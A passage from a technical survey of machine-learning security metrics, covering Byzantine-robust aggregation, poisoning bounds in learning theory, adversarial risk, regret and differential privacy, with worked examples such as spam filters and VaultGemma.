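f/(n − 2f).

To see why, suppose f = 2 and that, of ten workers, eight send 0 and two send 1. If the two who sent 1 are the attackers, the honest workers all agree, so the rule has to output 0. But the attackers might be two of those who sent 0. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875. The rule's output of 0 therefore has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. The formula gives the same ratio, 2/(10 − 4) = 1/3.

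Allouah and colleagues use κ to bound the result of training. After T rounds, the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most

4κG² + C/T,

where C depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss. G² limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ. More training removes the second term but not the first.

A small example shows what the first term means. Five honest workers send −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.2. Two attackers each send −10. The median of the seven values is −0.1, which is within the honest range but has the wrong sign. Its squared error is 0.61 times the honest variance, within the limit for a rule with a κ of 1, yet the server would adjust the model in the wrong direction. When honest workers' gradients vary this much relative to their average, attackers can stop training from progressing further.

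### Ranking the rules

A rule that is robust with κ = 2 is also robust with κ = 3, so a published κ may be larger than necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz et al., 2026) therefore defines κ\*, the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all inputs and all possible honest groups. Each rule has one κ\* for given n and f, and a lower κ\* means attackers can do less damage in the worst case. The paper calls this "an" optimal notion of robustness because someone who cared about something other than distance from the honest average would want a different criterion.

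Its main results concern MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of using only one. Practitioners generally prefer it to Krum because it discards fewer honest updates. The upper bound on MultiKrum's κ\* is constant for small m and then falls, so the bound is best when the server averages n − f updates. When there are few attackers, the bound starts to fall once the server averages about 17% of the updates.

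For two example settings, the formulas give these ranges for κ\*:

| Rule | 10 workers, 2 faulty | 100 workers, 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 1.00 to 7.77 | 1.20 to 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f updates | 1.33 to 4.43 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

MultiKrum has the better worst-case guarantee in both settings, but the ranges overlap, so its true κ\* may not be lower than Krum's. With ten workers, for example, Krum's could be 1.1 and MultiKrum's 1.4. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact values for the median and the trimmed mean as an open problem.

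They also describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report for the 2019 system AggregaThor, had already claimed to prove a weaker kind of Byzantine resilience for MultiKrum. Their result adds the bound on how far attackers can move the average.

### Robust but useless

A server that always outputs zero, whatever the workers send, tolerates any number of attackers but learns nothing. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, use this example to argue that a robust method must also be judged by how well it learns. A count of survivable faults gives the always-zero rule a perfect score. κ\* is a better measure here because it is infinite for this rule. If all honest workers send 5, their variance is zero, but the rule's output is still wrong.

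Yin's group asked how accurate a robust learner can be with a limited amount of data. Suppose there are m machines with k records each, all drawn from the same distribution, and a share α of the machines is faulty. For strongly convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, no method can have an error in the learned parameters below roughly

(1/√k)(α + 1/√m).

The expression leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 machines and 10,000 records on each, it equals 0.001 when no machine is faulty and 0.002 when ten are. Adding machines shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so if the faulty share stays the same, the error can keep falling only if each machine holds more data.

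Taking the trimmed mean of each parameter separately achieves this rate. The median adds an error of about 1/k, which is harmless if each machine has at least about as many records as there are machines. Yin and colleagues note that their rates may not be the best possible for models with many parameters.

These results answer part of the NIPS reviewer's complaint about accuracy. Robustness need not reduce accuracy much when nobody attacks, at least for simple models and similar data. Krum loses more accuracy because it discards all but one of the updates.

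### Are arbitrary updates realistic?

Some researchers have objected that the threat model is too pessimistic, especially where trusted organisations own the workers. Someone feeding bad data to an honest machine seems much more likely than a company's own servers sending carefully designed malicious gradients.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two kinds of attack are equivalent under certain conditions. It studies personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and all users share a global one. A penalty in the training objective pulls each local model and the global model towards each other.

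If an attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that converge, then by the theorem he can also get as close as he likes to that target by supplying a poisoned dataset and following the protocol honestly. Roughly, he finds a local model that would have the same effect on the global model as the gradient his false ones converge to, then supplies enough data for the system to learn that local model. The converse of this result also holds.

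For this to work, a user who provides enough consistent data must get the local model that the data describe, whatever other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that standard methods for linear and logistic regression can meet this condition. The theorem also requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and one of a few standard penalties. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them.

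Within these limits, the result answers the objection well. Securing the workers' software doesn't help if anyone can supply the data they use, and the proofs that no method can withstand certain gradient attacks also apply to poisoning. Poisoning may also be harder to detect, because the attacker can reveal his whole dataset and prove that he did every calculation correctly.

The paper also includes a defence, which is to penalise the plain distance between local and global models. Many systems penalise the squared distance, so an attacker's pull grows with his distance from the global model, much like the effect of an outlier on a mean. Penalising the plain distance keeps every user's pull within a fixed limit, and it gave effective protection in the paper's experiments.

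### When honest participants disagree

Hospitals that serve different populations will send different updates, so a hospital with many patients with a rare disease may look like an attacker, and an attacker can pretend to be such a hospital.

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that this problem affects the two main kinds of defence. Like cryptographers, they set up a game. A challenger prepares one benign and one malicious update and shows one of them to a participant. The participant must then tell which it is from the information he has.

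Distance-based defences such as MultiKrum reject updates that are too far from some reference point, but distance doesn't measure harm well. If two updates to a model with a million parameters differ by 0.01 in every parameter, the Euclidean distance between them is 10. A defence that allows this distance also allows an attacker to change a single parameter by 10. With a stricter limit, participants would also reject honest updates that contain something new. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that if participants can learn from one another, attackers can manipulate them to a similar extent.

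A rule called Bulyan partly addresses the problem of concentrated changes. It first selects n − 2f updates with a method such as Krum, then keeps only n − 4f values for each parameter (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019, *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*). This makes it harder for an attacker to make a huge change to one parameter, but the rule requires more than four workers for every attacker. It still can't distinguish a malicious change from an unusual but honest one.

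Behaviour-based defences instead test how an update affects the model's predictions. For example, a participant may reject updates that increase the error rate on its own test data. To do this well, it needs data that represent the whole task, and a participant with such data has little to gain from collaborating. A hospital that has never seen a certain disease has the most to learn about it from others, but is also the least able to notice false information about it. The paper presents a proof of this trade-off and experiments on existing defences.

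I expect a defender's best reply would draw on *Fixing by Mixing*, which came out a year before this criticism.

Nearest neighbour mixing adds a step in which the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a rule such as Krum or the median. In the five-value example, the four honest updates all become 1.0 and the attacker's becomes about 251.

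Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces κ to the order of f/n for any standard robust rule. The remaining error is proportional to the share of attackers and to the variation between honest workers, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10's small photos, mixing clearly outperformed earlier defences.

This shows that the damage has a limit, whereas with plain averaging it has none. It doesn't refute Raynal and Troncoso, since the same theory proves that some manipulation is unavoidable when data differ. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the use. Raynal and Troncoso accept that the risk may be tolerable in advertising but not in medicine or self-driving cars.

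### Who knows f?

The Byzantine model does fairly well on comparison. Anyone can compare two rules at the same n and f, and κ\* would make the comparison precise if researchers could calculate it for more rules.

The guarantees hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power who know everything about the system. But they concern gradients and parameters, while a buyer cares about lost mail or wrong diagnoses. A bound on the average gradient doesn't rule out a change that makes a spam filter block one particular sender.

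Suitability is the weakest point, because almost everything depends on f. The server needs f to run Krum and to decide how many values a trimmed mean should drop. One of the NIPS reviewers asked, "how should we know the number of adversaries f?" In practice people guess, and Yang and colleagues describe the figure as typically "a crude upper bound".

If the guess at the number of attackers is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end still includes the second of two huge values. Guessing too high weakens the guarantee, because the lowest possible κ rises with the number of attackers assumed. With ten workers, it is 0.13 for one attacker, 0.33 for two, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. Krum's original proof covers at most three attackers in this case.

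How well anyone can guess the number of faulty participants depends on who is taking part. A company that runs its own data centre can check how often its machines fail, although a bug in shared software could affect all of them at once. Ten hospitals that train a model together at least know who the members are, and can consider how many of them an intruder could plausibly break into.

An open online service is in a much worse position. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If a spam filter learns from users' reports and anyone can open an account, the spammer chooses f. He can keep opening accounts until he controls more than half of all accounts, and then no rule in this model can guarantee anything. The service can make accounts harder to get or check who is behind them, but its security then rests mainly on those checks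 and on what a fake account costs.

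## Learning theory: PAC bounds and empirical risk minimisation

Unlike the Byzantine model, learning theory directly bounds a model's error rate, such as the share of mail a spam filter will misclassify. The standard theory has no attacker, so researchers have had to add one, and their results depend heavily on what they let the attacker do.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Suppose a filter blocks every message that contains a word on its blocklist, and its developers choose the list from 20 candidate words. This gives 2^20, or about a million, possible rules, a set that learning theorists call a hypothesis class, H. Suppose also that one of these rules classifies every message correctly. The developers collect random messages, label them correctly and pick a rule that makes no mistakes on them. How many messages do they need before they can trust that rule?

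The developers will accept an error rate of at most ε, and a probability of at most δ that an unlucky sample gives them a rule with a higher error rate. A learner is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if its rule has a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the messages come from. Leslie Valiant introduced this definition in 1984.

A rule with an error rate above ε gets a random message right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m messages right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are |H| rules, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

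m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.86 and 4.61. Their sum, 18.47, divided by 0.05 gives 370 messages. This number grows slowly with confidence, rising only to 554 when δ falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. Halving ε, which demands more accuracy, doubles it.

Many classes are infinite, such as the class of filters that can give each word any score. Theorists measure such a class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways but can never do this with four, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of examples needed is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

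### Excess risk

Usually no rule in the class is right about everything. The standard method in that case is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes all supervised learning as ERM with different loss functions. Here the PAC guarantee limits the excess risk, which is the gap between the risk of the chosen rule and the risk of the best rule in the class. Keeping the excess risk below ε takes a number of examples that grows with 1/ε².

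Suppose the best blocklist misclassifies 4% of mail and the developers' list misclassifies 6%. No algorithm choosing from the same lists could do better than 4%, so only the other two percentage points, the excess risk, are due to the algorithm. Excess risk is therefore a natural way to compare algorithms and to measure the error an attacker adds. Villa and colleagues subtract a system's ordinary errors from the attacker's success rate for much the same reason.

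Excess risk is only useful for comparing algorithms that choose from the same class of rules. An algorithm with only one rule to choose from has zero excess risk, even if that rule is useless. A buyer comparing filters of different designs therefore needs their total risk.

### Rare messages and changed distributions

The PAC guarantee concerns average loss. Kearns and Li point out in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can ignore examples it is very unlikely to meet, because they add negligible error. If one kind of message makes up one in 10,000, the chance that any appear among 370 training messages is under 4%, and misclassifying every message of that kind uses only a five-hundredth of a 5% error allowance. A classifier can therefore meet the guarantee and still have blind spots that a spammer can exploit. Papernot and colleagues note that, in the extreme case,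 a model can have 100% accuracy and still misclassify many inputs, as long as those inputs have probability zero in the distribution it learned from.

The guarantee also assumes that training data and future data come from the same distribution. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, describes an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model would still assign a patient who is only nearsighted to one of these three classes. It would do so even if it had learned its training distribution perfectly, so more data from that distribution wouldn't help.

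### Malicious noise

Valiant added an attacker to his model in 1985, and Kearns and Li worked out how much damage this attacker can do. With probability η, he replaces a training example with anything he likes. He knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The test data stay clean. Kearns and Li proved that for practically any class of interest, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

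η < ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.05 the limit is 1/21, so an error below 5% is unachievable once the attacker corrupts about 4.8% of the examples.

The proof uses two rules that the learner can't tell apart. For example, both might treat adverts as spam and personal letters as legitimate. Rule A also treats newsletters as spam and invoices as legitimate, and rule B does the opposite. If A is correct, 95% of real spam is adverts and 5% is newsletters, and the attacker adds invoices labelled as spam. With η = 1/21, every 21 spam examples then contain on average 19 adverts, one newsletter and one invoice. If B is correct, the real spam includes invoices and the attacker adds newsletters, which produces the same mixture. The attacker does the same with the legitimate mail. The learner therefore has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 5% of the spam and 5% of the legitimate mail.

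A larger sample doesn't help, because it has the same mixture. Even below the limit, the attacker increases the number of examples a learner needs. If η is Δ below the limit, that number is on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. For ε = 0.05 and d = 20, that is about 2,500 examples when Δ is one percentage point and 70,000 when Δ is a tenth of a point, ignoring constant factors.

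Kearns and Li show that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule that disagrees least often with the sample, works for a target error ε whenever the sample is large enough and the corruption rate η is below ε/4. For a 5% target, ERM therefore works with corruption below 1.25%, though finding the best rule may take impractically long.

The damage comes from the attacker's freedom to choose the bad examples. If labels flip at random instead, efficient algorithms for several standard classes can tolerate any flip rate below one half. Learners that see only positive or only negative examples are much more fragile. For rules that require some combination of 51 yes-or-no features, a learner that trains only on positive examples can't guarantee an error below 5% once η reaches 0.1%.

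Kearns and Li's attacker can't choose which examples he replaces. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare him with a "nasty" attacker, who sees the whole training set before choosing. With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error proportional to η against either attacker. Efficient learners that must work for every distribution also do about equally well against both.

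But when the distribution is fixed, efficient learners can tolerate far less nasty noise than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. For any ratio r, they then construct a class that an efficient learner can learn accurately despite malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. A budget of "1% of the training data" is therefore incomplete unless it also states whether the adversary or chance picks the 1%. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same example twice with opposite labels.

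### Poisoning aimed at one prediction

Nelson's focused attack on SpamBayes aimed to block a single email. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of attack in general. The attacker sees both the training set and the test input, and may replace up to a share η of the training examples. The learner's error is the probability that the attacker can force a mistake on a random test input. If some rule in the class is perfect, the best error any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

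A simple case shows where the d comes from. Suppose 20 senders each account for 1% of a company's mail, and the filter has to learn separately whether each one is a spammer. An attacker with a budget of 1% can replace roughly all the training examples from one sender, so the filter can only guess about that sender. Because he chooses the sender after seeing the test message, all 20 are vulnerable. Together, the 20 senders account for 20% of the mail, and half the guesses are wrong, so the error is about 10%. An attacker who had to commit to one sender in advance would cause an error of only 0.5%.

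The learner that achieves this rate can also certify, for each prediction, how many training examples an attacker could replace without changing the prediction. For most inputs, the certificate covers about the attacker's whole budget. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable.

Targeted attacks are more harmful when no rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to have at least twice the error rate of the best rule. If the best rule is wrong almost half the time, the learner can be wrong almost every time.

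*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that randomness helps. Its learner picks a rule at random, and the probability of picking a given rule falls exponentially as that rule's training errors rise. This keeps the excess error to at most about √(dη), and no learner can do much better.

The lower bound is easiest to see with a coin. The learner watches many tosses, of which the attacker may change 1%, and then predicts one more toss that the attacker has already seen. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good learner almost always predicts heads, and at 40% it almost never does. In between, its probability of predicting heads must rise by nearly 100 percentage points, an average of about ten for every two-point change in the coin, so some two-point stretch must be at least this steep. If the coin is in the middle of that stretch, the attacker can make it look one point higher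 or lower, whichever makes the learner more likely to be wrong, and this lowers the learner's accuracy by about five percentage points. A deterministic learner loses more accuracy because its prediction flips all at once.

Collecting more data doesn't remove this excess error, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force the excess error at infinitely many sample sizes. Keeping the learner's random choices secret is unnecessary, because for any learner that relies on secrecy there is another with the same guarantee against an attacker who sees those choices.

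For an attacker who controls 1% of the training data, the formulas give these figures, again without constant factors:

| Attack on the training data | Best achievable added error | d = 1 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | η | 1% | 1% |
| Targeted, some rule is perfect | dη | 1% | 20% |
| Targeted, no rule is perfect | √(dη) | 10% | 45% |

### Adversarial risk

Evasion leaves the training data alone, so the theory has to change the loss instead. Let U(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker may turn x, such as all images in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount. The adversarial risk of a rule h is

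R_U(h) = E[ max over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y) ],

where the average is over examples (x, y). For a classifier, this is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change causes an error, so robust accuracy is one minus this figure. If U(x) contains only x, it is the ordinary risk.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that minimising robust error on the training data, the obvious way to learn a robust rule, can fail even when a perfectly robust rule exists. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered examples, approximates this method.

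In rough outline, their construction uses 300 spam messages, each with many possible misspelled variants. Every filter in the class catches all 300 originals but misses one variant of each of 100 messages. There is a filter for every choice of 100 messages, and no two filters miss the same variant. If only 200 of the messages ever arrive, the filter whose missed variants all belong to the other 100 is perfectly robust in practice.

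A learner that has seen 100 messages can find many filters with no flaws on those messages. But the filter it chooses still has 100 flaws, all on messages it hasn't seen, and on average at least half of the messages with flaws will arrive. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 25% on average, although it is zero on the training data. A larger sample would solve this example, but Montasser and colleagues combine ever larger versions of it into a single class, for which no sample size is enough. That class has a VC dimension of 1, so it would be very easy to learn without an attacker.

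This applies to "proper" learners, which must output a rule from the class. In the example, a majority vote of any three filters catches everything, because no variant gets past more than one of them. Montasser and colleagues proved that "improper" learners, which may combine rules in this way, can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. However, their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with d.

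Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential dependence on d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) trains many robust rules on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. When a perfectly robust rule exists, the number of examples required grows only linearly with d. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) reaches the same rate with a different resampling scheme and also finds the optimal rate when no perfect rule exists. Whether or not a perfect rule exists, the rate matches that of ordinary PAC learning up to a constant factor, whatever changes U allows.

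Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability one half, train a robust rule on what remains, and let the rules from all possible subsets vote. If the vote would go wrong on some altered version of an example when that example is missing from the data, then at least half the rules trained without the example must be wrong on that altered version, while every rule trained with it is right. A rule's mistakes therefore show which examples its subset lacked. If there were many such examples, the rules would have more distinct error patterns than a class with low VC dimension d allows, so there are at most 60d of them, however large the sample is.

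The conclusion that robustness needs no additional data is narrower than it sounds because the constant is large. With d = 20, the limit of 60d guarantees an average error of 5% only with about 24,000 examples or more. The million blocklists have a VC dimension of at most 20, but if one of them is perfectly robust, the counting argument that gave 370 messages applies unchanged to adversarial risk.

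The result also compares worst cases over all distributions, and the gap between the number of examples needed for robust and ordinary learning can be much larger on a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite earlier work on data from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples but robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

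Learning to resist an attacker can also take more computation. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that can use the class only by calling a robust-training routine needs up to 2^(d+1) − 1 calls, which is about two million for d = 20. Without an attacker, a vote of three ordinary training runs is enough. For linear classifiers, the number of calls grows only in proportion to d.

The theorem compares the learner only with the most robust rule in the class. If every neural network of a certain design has an adversarial risk of 60%, a learner that reaches 60% satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

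### Regret

Online learning does not assume that data come from any distribution. Suppose a mail service has N filters, called experts, and follows one of them for each message. After each message, it learns which filters were right. Its regret after T messages is the number of mistakes it has made minus the number made by the best single filter.

A standard method gives every filter a weight, multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction whenever the filter errs, and chooses a filter at random in proportion to the weights. With the right fraction, the expected regret is at most

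√(T ln N / 2)

for every possible sequence of messages. With 16 filters and 10,000 messages this is about 118 mistakes, or 1.2% of the mail. The share shrinks as T grows, and nobody has to assume that tomorrow's mail resembles today's.

The spammer must not know the random choice before he sends a message. If he could always predict the service's decision, he could make it wrong every time.

Regret also doesn't account for how the attacker reacts, because it is calculated from the messages that actually arrived. Imagine a spammer who does little harm as long as the service uses filter A. If the service tries filter B, he notices and starts a campaign that gets past both. The service then makes mistakes on nearly every message, but its regret is low because A would have missed those messages too. The campaign would never have happened if the service had stayed with A. A stricter measure, policy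 regret, compares the service's mistakes with those it would have made if it had used A from the start, given how the spammer would have behaved. But no method can keep policy regret low against every attacker who remembers the whole history.

### Is there no free lunch?

Papernot and colleagues make a more general argument about the cost of attackers. They call an attack α-effective if it changes the distribution of inputs so much that even the best rule in the class for the new distribution loses α more than the best rule did on the original one. If such an attacker is present with probability q, and L is the lowest risk that the class achieves without attacks, then every rule in the class has an expected loss of at least

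L + qα.

With L = 5%, α = 10% and q = 0.3, L + qα is 8%. In a second theorem, the defender switches to a richer class of rules, whose best rule has a loss at least β lower than that of the original class's best rule on any distribution. This lowers the figure to L + qα − β, or 5% if β is 3%.

The first theorem follows almost directly from the definition. Any rule loses at least L without an attack and at least L + α with one, so its average loss is at least L + qα, where q is the probability of an attack. The paper leaves open the more important question of whether α-effective attacks exist for a given class and attack budget. It does sketch a plausible case, in which a straight line separates most of the data well but fails badly in a sparse corner where the true boundary is curved.

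The theorem doesn't show that robust models must be less accurate, since the same rule might be best with and without the attack. Papernot and colleagues themselves call robustness versus accuracy a false choice, because nobody can fool a classifier that is right about every input. The trade-off they mean comes from limited data, which richer hypothesis classes tend to overfit. That concern is reasonable, but neither theorem is evidence for it, because both assume enough data to eliminate overfitting.

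The benefit in the second theorem also depends on the attacker continuing to use an attack designed for the simpler class. A defender should expect him to look for one that works against the richer class, and the paper acknowledges that the benefit disappears if he finds it.

### From theorems to products

Learning theory is more useful for comparing threat models than for comparing products. The poisoning figures show that the same 1% budget can do 20 times as much damage when the attacker has a target, which would be hard to learn from tests. But two filters can both achieve the optimal rate and still differ by a large constant factor, which matters a great deal to a buyer.

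The impossibility results are also useful in practice. If a company needs an error below 5% but can't keep corruption under 4.8%, no algorithm can guarantee that error, so the company should work on checking its data instead.

For large neural networks, the standard bounds guarantee nothing. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible rules. The formula that required 370 messages now requires about 444 million examples. With the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, it gives an upper bound of 444 on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Networks of this size do well on these photos, so the bound doesn't account for whatever makes them work. Bounds based on the VC dimension have the same problem, and today's largest models have many thousands of times more parameters. Bounds tailored to a particular trained network can be much tighter.

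For ordinary risk, a buyer can avoid the problem by testing the finished model on new data. That leaves only one rule to check, so ln|H| is zero. A filter that makes no mistakes on 93 random messages then has an error rate below 5% with 99% confidence. Testing adversarial risk this way would require finding the worst allowed change to each test message, which is rarely feasible for a large network.

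Suitability depends on whether anyone can write down U and η for the real attacker. For photos, a limit on the change to each pixel is at least easy to state. For spam, U(x) should contain every message that would sell the same product, and nobody can list them all.

A company can estimate η by having staff check a random sample of the training mail, which is easier than estimating the number of faulty machines. If they find nothing wrong in 500 messages, η is below about 0.9% with 99% confidence. This assumes that staff can recognise a poisoned message, and they can't recognise the harmless-looking emails that Barreno and colleagues describe. For a targeted attack on a class with d = 20, even an η of 0.9% allows an error on the order of 18%.

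## Differential privacy: a formal metric that is in use

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can find out about the training data from the trained model, such as whether a spam filter's training set included a particular email. The guarantee depends on how the training procedure handles each record, not on what the network learns, so it is useful for large neural networks, unlike the standard bounds from learning theory. Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau use it, according to *拥有数据的同时隐藏数据*, an introduction on Cloudflare's blog.

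### A survey with coins

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. This method is called randomised response.

A tax cheat says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. A cheat is therefore only three times as likely to say "yes" as an honest taxpayer, and anyone who does can attribute the answer to the coin. The researchers can still estimate the share of cheats, p, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "yes", about 30% have cheated.

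Differential privacy generalises this idea. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

For the survey, a dataset is one person's true answer. Each reply is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so the survey satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy, and at ε = 0 (with δ = 0) the output reveals nothing about the record.

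In the survey, people add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust anyone. More often, an organisation collects the true data and adds noise to the result. This needs much less noise for the same ε, but people have to trust the organisation.

The δ is an allowance for failures. A program that publishes one random record out of N satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, although it always exposes somebody, so δ should be well below 1/N. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) uses 1/N², or one in a million, in an example with 1,000 records.

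### How privacy losses add up

If the researchers repeat the survey with new coin flips, a cheat says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, so ε doubles to ln 9. This is an example of composition, the rule that the ε of two releases from the same data is at most the sum of their separate values.

Any post-processing of the output leaves ε unchanged unless it uses the original data again. A company that publishes a model trained with differential privacy therefore doesn't have to predict what attackers will do with it.

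Group privacy covers several records at once. If two datasets differ in k records, we can turn one into the other in k steps, changing one record at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so k steps multiply it by at most e^(kε). Any δ also grows, faster than linearly in k.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard method for private training, as *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes it, is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

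1. The program picks a random batch of training examples.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the model.

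Clipping limits how far one example can move the total, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Random batches also help, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the example. Every step loses some privacy, and a separate calculation called privacy accounting gives a much tighter bound on the total loss than adding up the steps' ε values.

For a given σ, the noise is the same size whatever the batch size, so its relative effect is smaller in a larger batch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of a language model trained with differential privacy, advises developers to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than they would without it.

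### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a model's training data did or did not include a certain email. Whatever he then sees is at most e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other (ignoring δ). His odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, which is a probability of

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest probability, starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
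|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% | 99.99% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker who starts from even odds to become almost certain. It still limits how well he can guess a secret with many possible values. If a record contains a random ten-digit number, his chance of guessing it rises from 1 in 10 billion to at most about 3 in 10 million. For a four-digit PIN, though, the limit is 30%.

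The true risk may also be well below the limit. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues analyse the case where a number is hidden by adding normally distributed noise, with ε = 1 and δ at one in a million. The best possible attacker is right about 54% of the time, while the limit is 73%. They had to analyse that particular kind of noise to get the lower figure, because nobody can infer it from ε alone.

Some published values of ε are so large that the theorem gives no practical protection. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) tests a tool that rewrites documents to hide who wrote them, using the original developers' settings of ε = 500, 1,000 and 1,500 per document. Even at ε = 500, the theorem's bound is a factor of e^500, or about 10^217, so anyone who claims that the rewritten text protects its author has to rely on tests.

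### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used VaultGemma as its evidence that the method works at production scale.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who starts from even odds about whether Google trained on a particular sequence can therefore reach at most 88% confidence.

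Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence appeared in about one batch in 25,000, or about four times during training. δ is slightly larger than 1/N, where N is the number of sequences. This is less of a concern because DP-SGD doesn't fail by publishing a random record, and because the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a larger ε.

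The report compares VaultGemma with a recent model of the same size and with GPT-2, which came out in 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma performs about as well as a non-private model from about five years earlier. Privacy does not explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the data and design of the older Gemma 2.

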